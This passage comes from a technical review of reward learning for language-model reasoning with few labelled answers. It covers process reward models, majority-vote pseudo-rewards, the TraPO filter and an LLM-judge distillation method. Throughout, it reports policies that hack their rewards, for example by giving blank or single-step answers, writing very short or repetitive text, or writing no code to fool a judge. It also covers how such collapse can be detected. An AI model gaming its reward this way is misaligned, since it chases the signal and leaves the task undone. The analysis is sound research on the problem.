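The second exploit arises partly because the training method gives a response approximately the lowest reward of any of its steps. Adding steps can therefore lower the reward but not raise it. A correct ten-step solution whose steps score between 0.90 and 0.99 earns about 0.90, while its best-scoring step alone could earn 0.99. The unsupervised model may have scored the single step correctly, in which case the failure lay in treating a good beginning as a good solution. A high reward for blank lines, by contrast, is an error in the reward model.

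Where the unsupervised reward did not cause a collapse, it improved the true reward, here the share of correct final answers. Averaged over three tests, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 47.3% with the unsupervised reward and 43.2% when trained on verified final answers. It scored 45.8% with the supervised reward, but only at the last checkpoint saved before the collapse. This result is therefore better evidence about exploitation than the accuracy gains from self-training or ConsistRM.

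Adding verified answers for 10% of the problems did not prevent collapse with the supervised model, and in one run the collapse came earlier. The collapses were easy to detect because response length dropped sharply while the reward and the divergence from the starting model jumped. A developer can monitor all three without knowing the true reward.

### A run with exchanged labels

One reward model learned from human labels by supervised training, and the other learned from the language model's joint score by reinforcement learning. Either the difference in labels or the difference in training method could have caused the different exploits.

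Gadetsky and colleagues therefore trained a third reward model with supervision, like the first, but replaced the human labels with step labels generated by the unsupervised model. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B on the third model's rewards. If supervised training caused the blank responses, they should have returned.

The policy still exploited the reward, but by writing a complete solution as one long step. Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that the type of exploit depends mainly on the pattern of the labels, not on the training method.

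The evidence supports only the narrower conclusion that the labels account for the blank responses. The training method may still affect the details, since the third model's policy wrote whole solutions while the unsupervised model's policy wrote only an opening step. The run also doesn't explain why human labels led to a high reward for blank lines, or why the unsupervised model took longer to exploit.

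The long single steps may not have reduced the true reward. In the example that Gadetsky and colleagues published, the policy avoided step-by-step scoring, which defeats the purpose of a process reward model, but its solution was still correct.

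## Reasoning models trained on a few verified answers

Many mathematics questions have a single final answer, so a program can compare a language model's answer with the known one and give a reward of 1 or 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it needs no reward model. When only some questions have known answers, researchers often have the model attempt each of the others several times and give a reward of 1 to every attempt that reaches the most common answer.

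This pseudo-reward is a voting rule with no parameters, not a reward model trained on annotations, and its errors change whenever the policy's answers change. The comparison with reward models is still useful because the questions with known answers correspond to annotated data, the others correspond to unlabelled experience, and a policy can raise the pseudo-reward without solving more questions. Researchers can measure this directly because they use datasets with known answers and hide some of those answers during training.

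### When the majority is wrong

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a question whose correct answer is 15. Five attempts answer 12 and three answer 15, so the wrong attempts receive a reward of 1 and the correct ones 0. A widely used training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Here the mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation 0.484:

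answer 12: (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = +0.77
answer 15: (0 − 0.625)/0.484 = −1.29.

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely, so it strengthens the error. Scoring with the known answer would have produced advantages with the opposite signs, −0.77 and +1.29. Some versions of GRPO leave out the division, which changes the advantages to +0.375 and −0.625 but keeps their signs.

Unlike the confidence-filtered pseudo-labels described earlier, the basic rule accepts every majority, however narrow. If all eight attempts later give the answer 12, every pseudo-reward is at its maximum of 1 and every advantage is 0, so the question no longer provides a training signal to change the model's answer.

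He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analysed how repeated voting changes the policy. If the algorithm fully optimises the voted reward in each round, with a penalty of strength β for leaving the current policy, the odds of the majority answer grow by a factor of e^(1/β) per round. With β = 1, the share of attempts that answer 12 rises from 0.63 to 0.82, 0.92 and 0.97 over three rounds. They prove that this process, which they call sharpening, ends with the policy giving only the initial majority answer, provided that the majority never switches and its share keeps growing.

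The proof fits questions with a clear favourite better than close ones. If the model answers 12 with probability 5/8 and otherwise gives the correct answer, 15, then 15 still wins about 14% of majority votes over eight attempts, and an early win could reverse the process. The proof also assumes that the penalty is measured from the latest policy. A penalty measured from a fixed starting model would let the odds grow by e^(1/β) only once, but at β = 0.01 that factor is so large that the penalty would offer no practical protection.

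### Voted reward and true reward

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small language model, on about 17,000 mathematics questions using only votes. Their study tracks several quantities that a single training curve would hide:

- the voted reward, averaged over attempts
- the true reward, which is the share of attempts that are correct
- label accuracy, the share of questions whose majority answer is correct
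- reward accuracy, the share of attempts whose voted reward equals the true one

In the example, these are 0.625, 0.375, 0 and 0. If two of the three attempts that answered 15 had answered 9 instead, their reward of 0 would have been correct, and reward accuracy would have been 25% even though the majority answer was still wrong.

Early in training, the voted reward worked at least as well as the known answers on three competition tests. Later, the voted reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test scores fell. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty and the number of attempts, and performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable settings, training still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the questions.

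Four other self-generated rewards, which measure the model's confidence in its own words, also deteriorated. One multiplies the probabilities of all the words in a response. At a probability of 0.9 per word, 10 words score 0.35 and 100 words score 0.00003, so the policy learned to write very short answers. Two others reward low average uncertainty, which a policy can achieve by repeating itself. The vote depends only on the final answer, so it does not create these incentives, and it was one of the two rewards that deteriorated most slowly.

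### What predicts collapse

He and colleagues trained on random sets of 32 to 16,384 questions, each for 600 steps of 32 questions. Training on 32 or 128 questions was stable, while training on 512 or more led to exploitation. Repetition did not cause the exploitation, since each question appeared 600 times in the 32-question set and only about once in the 16,384-question set. Training on the 40 questions of a test set, without their answers, was also stable and raised scores on that test and on another.

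He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set of questions changes the model's answers to those questions without altering its general behaviour. After 600 steps on 32 questions, the KL divergence from the starting model was only 0.057, about half the figure for 512 questions. A simpler mechanism may also contribute, in which the model's attempts at a few questions soon become unanimous. If the algorithm compares rewards within a group of attempts, unanimous groups provide no training signal. A large set keeps supplying questions on which the attempts still disagree.

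Stability did not depend on correct votes. In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 questions on which the initial majority was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, label accuracy was zero, yet scores on two competition tests had improved. This resembles Li and colleagues' finding that offline agents can learn good behaviour from meaningless rewards. He and colleagues cite one explanation, that early gains come from learning the right output format, which a model can learn even from wrong votes. A rise in test scores is therefore weak evidence that the pseudo-reward was accurate.

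Using one of the confidence rewards, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 questions. The model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong in only three cases. In the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer it already preferred. They also trained on six questions where the highest-rewarded attempt was mostly wrong, and two questions outside the training set went from wrong to right. But both had already done so when the model was trained on them directly, so they were not a random choice.

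How long a voted reward stays accurate also depends on the starting model. Reward accuracy for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B fell almost to zero by step 200, while a related model that had already trained on worked solutions stayed above 80%. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40. He et al. propose using the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% to predict how much a model would gain from ordinary training with known answers. Across seven models, those that collapsed later tended to gain more, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than the full training.

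This indicator requires known answers, because someone has to compare voted rewards with true ones to see when reward accuracy has fallen below 1%. The paper describes it as needing none, but that is true only of the voting run itself. A team without known answers would have to verify a sample of questions or find a substitute signal.

He and colleagues see more promise in tasks where checking is easier than solving. In one such task, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and its own judgement of whether the solution is correct serves as the reward. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200 as the policy began to exploit the judgement, but recovered and stayed above 50%, while the true reward kept rising. The result depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. The smaller base model learned with one wording of the checking prompt and failed with another.

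### Choosing unlabelled questions by their learning curves

*TraPO* starts from a mixed reward, in which attempts at labelled questions earn the true reward and attempts at unlabelled questions earn the voted reward. It then adds a filter meant to identify the unlabelled questions whose votes can be trusted.

At each epoch, or pass through the data, the model makes eight attempts at every question. The pass rate of a labelled question is the share of correct attempts. For an unlabelled question, the share that agrees with the majority takes its place. The sequence of pass rates over the epochs is the question's trajectory. For the first few epochs, only labelled questions update the model. After that, the method compares each unlabelled trajectory u with the average trajectory v of the questions it already trusts, which at first are the labelled ones. The comparison uses cosine similarity:

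similarity = Σ uₜvₜ / (√Σuₜ² × √Σvₜ²).

The method trains on the 10% of unlabelled questions with the highest similarity and on any others above a threshold of about 0.4 or 0.5. It adds their trajectories to the trusted set and repeats the selection at the next epoch.

Suppose the trusted questions' average pass rate rises from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

| Unlabelled question | Pass rates over four epochs | Similarity |
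|---|---|---|
| Gradual improvement | 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Growing agreement on the wrong answer 12 | 0.63, 0.82, 0.92, 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Unanimous from the start | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.91 |
| Growing disagreement | 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.67 |

The ranking is sensible, but when voting reinforces a wrong answer, the pass rate changes much as it does when the model learns successfully. The initial epochs guard against this because an unlabelled question's pass rate can change during them only through what the model learns from labelled questions. This protection ends once the method selects a question whose majority answer is wrong. Voting then reinforces the error, the question's pass rate rises, and the method adds its trajectory to the trusted set.

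All four questions also pass the threshold. Pass rates are never negative, so the published formula gives a high similarity to almost any pair of trajectories. Yet accuracy in the experiments varied with the threshold. It was 39.4% at 0.1, 42.6% at 0.5 and 39.6% at 0.7. These results are hard to reconcile with the formula, so the code may calculate similarity differently.

There is direct evidence that trajectories carry useful information. Accuracy was more than 40 percentage points higher on the 10% of unlabelled questions with the most similar trajectories than on the 10% with the least similar. That comparison used true pass rates, but the team also found a strong positive relationship with voted pass rates.

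### Accuracy with 1,000 and 4,000 known answers

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of mathematics questions and on three tests of other subjects.

| Training | Questions with known answers | Questions without | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 19.0% | 15.4% |
| Votes only | 0 | 45,000 | 38.2% | 52.4% |
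| Known answers only | 1,000 | 0 | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Known answers and all votes | 1,000 | 3,000 | 39.2% | 50.2% |
| TraPO | 1,000 | 3,000 | 42.6% | 56.1% |
| Known answers only | 4,000 | 0 | 43.1% | 56.7% |
| TraPO | 4,000 | 12,000 | 45.6% | 59.7% |
| Known answers only | 45,000 | 0 | 45.5% | 57.3% |

Training on 1,000 questions with known answers gave slightly higher accuracy in mathematics than training on 45,000 questions with answers chosen by vote. Adding 3,000 voted questions to the 1,000 did not help without a filter. With the filter, adding them raised accuracy by 3.2 points, which is most of the 3.7-point gain from training on 4,000 known answers rather than 1,000. Accuracy was 39.7% when the team chose 30% of the unlabelled questions at random and 41.8% when it chose the same number by their trajectories, so training on fewer voted questions explains little of the improvement.

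The headline result of *TraPO*, that 4,000 known answers can replace 45,000, needs more caution. The method scored lower than full supervision on two of the six mathematics sets and equally on a third, although according to the abstract it won on every benchmark. The averages differ by only 0.1 points, which is less than the spread of about 0.4 across three runs of the smaller experiment. Known answers also brought diminishing returns, since going from 4,000 to 45,000 added just 2.4 points. *TraPO* suggests that more passes through a smaller dataset may partly explain the result. A run with known answers for all 16,000 questions would have separated this effect from that of the unlabelled data, but the published comparisons don't include one.

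The benefit also depends on the settings. When the method accepted the top 50% of unlabelled questions instead of 10%, accuracy fell to 38.5%, below the accuracy from training on 1,000 known answers alone. Extending the labelled-only phase from two epochs to eight raised accuracy from 39.2% to 43.1%.

### Whether known answers anchor the reward

With the mixed reward alone, known answers cannot serve as the anchor that *TraPO* describes. The five attempts that answer 12 still receive a reward of 1, however many labelled questions the designers add. Known answers help only if training on them changes the majority answer on other questions, or if the designers use them to filter out bad votes.

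The first effect can be weak, as the project's baselines show. In a second experiment, 1,000 mathematics questions had known answers and 1,000 questions from other subjects did not. With unfiltered votes on the second group, the model scored 35.2% in mathematics, below the 39.4% it scored in the main experiment when trained on 1,000 known answers alone. TraPO, which filters the votes, scored 41.0%, so most of the improvement comes from the filter.

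These accuracies are weak evidence about collapse, because the team picked the best checkpoint of each run. Training curves for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are better evidence. Training on votes alone collapsed within tens of steps, while TraPO improved steadily. The comparison doesn't include a run that combines known answers with unfiltered votes, so it cannot show whether known answers would have been enough without the filter.

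Another way to limit the damage is to rely less on the vote. *DECOMPOSERL* (Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro, 2026) trains a model to check factual claims by asking and answering a series of questions before giving a verdict of supported or refuted. On unlabelled claims, it drops the reward for a correct final verdict and instead tests whether a separate judge model can reach the majority verdict from the answers alone. Four of its seven rewards, including those for well-formed and varied questions, need no verdict. The paper reports better results than its baselines with only 10% of claims labelled.

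Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, provide a more direct test of anchoring, though not with votes. They train small language models, called students, to write short Python programs that solve school mathematics problems. On unlabelled questions, a larger language model reads the program without running it and answers whether it is correct. The pseudo-reward comes from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

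r̃ = p(yes) / (p(yes) + p(no)), or 0 if this is below 0.35.

Probabilities of 0.6 for yes and 0.2 for no give a reward of 0.75. The judge does not change during training, so it is closer to a frozen reward model than voting is. Before training, the judge scored a correct program above an incorrect one in 88% of pairs on one set of problems and 93% on another.

In one experiment, about 3,000 questions had known answers and 385,000 had none. Some runs also used a reranker, a classifier trained to recognise correct solutions. The table shows the accuracy of two student models.

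| Rewards | Galactica-125M | CodeGen-350M |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers only | 40.1% | 41.4% |
| Judge only | 44.5% | Collapse |
| Reranker only | Collapse | Collapse |
| Known answers and judge | 47.0% | 41.8% |
| Known answers and reranker | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| All three | 44.3% | 46.6% |

In a published example of exploitation, the student wrote no code after the question, and the judge scored this above a reasonable but incorrect program. The student switched suddenly from normal behaviour to this exploit. Three of the four runs without known answers collapsed, while none of the six runs with them did. This supports the idea that known answers act as an anchor, but they also made up half the weight of the training objective, so they may have delayed the exploitation rather than prevented it.

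An appendix by Shen and colleagues describes exceptions. The policy occasionally kept exploiting the judge on unlabelled questions even though the labelled ones gave a sound signal, and this could drastically slow training or end in collapse. A policy that can tell the two groups apart gets the most reward by solving the labelled questions and exploiting the judge on the rest. Known answers are therefore better at discouraging a trick that the policy would use on every question, such as always writing nothing, than one it uses only on unlabelled questions. Gadetsky and colleagues added known answers for 10% of problems alongside a supervised process reward model, and this also failed to prevent collapse.

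Shen and colleagues tried two fixes for CodeGen-350M on one unlabelled dataset. They added an instruction to show full reasoning and set the judge's reward to 0 for any program shorter than four lines. With both fixes, the student reached 37.0% on the main test, compared with 26.9% when trained on known answers alone. But some runs then collapsed because they received only zero rewards, and the fixes lowered accuracy in runs where the student had not been exploiting the judge.
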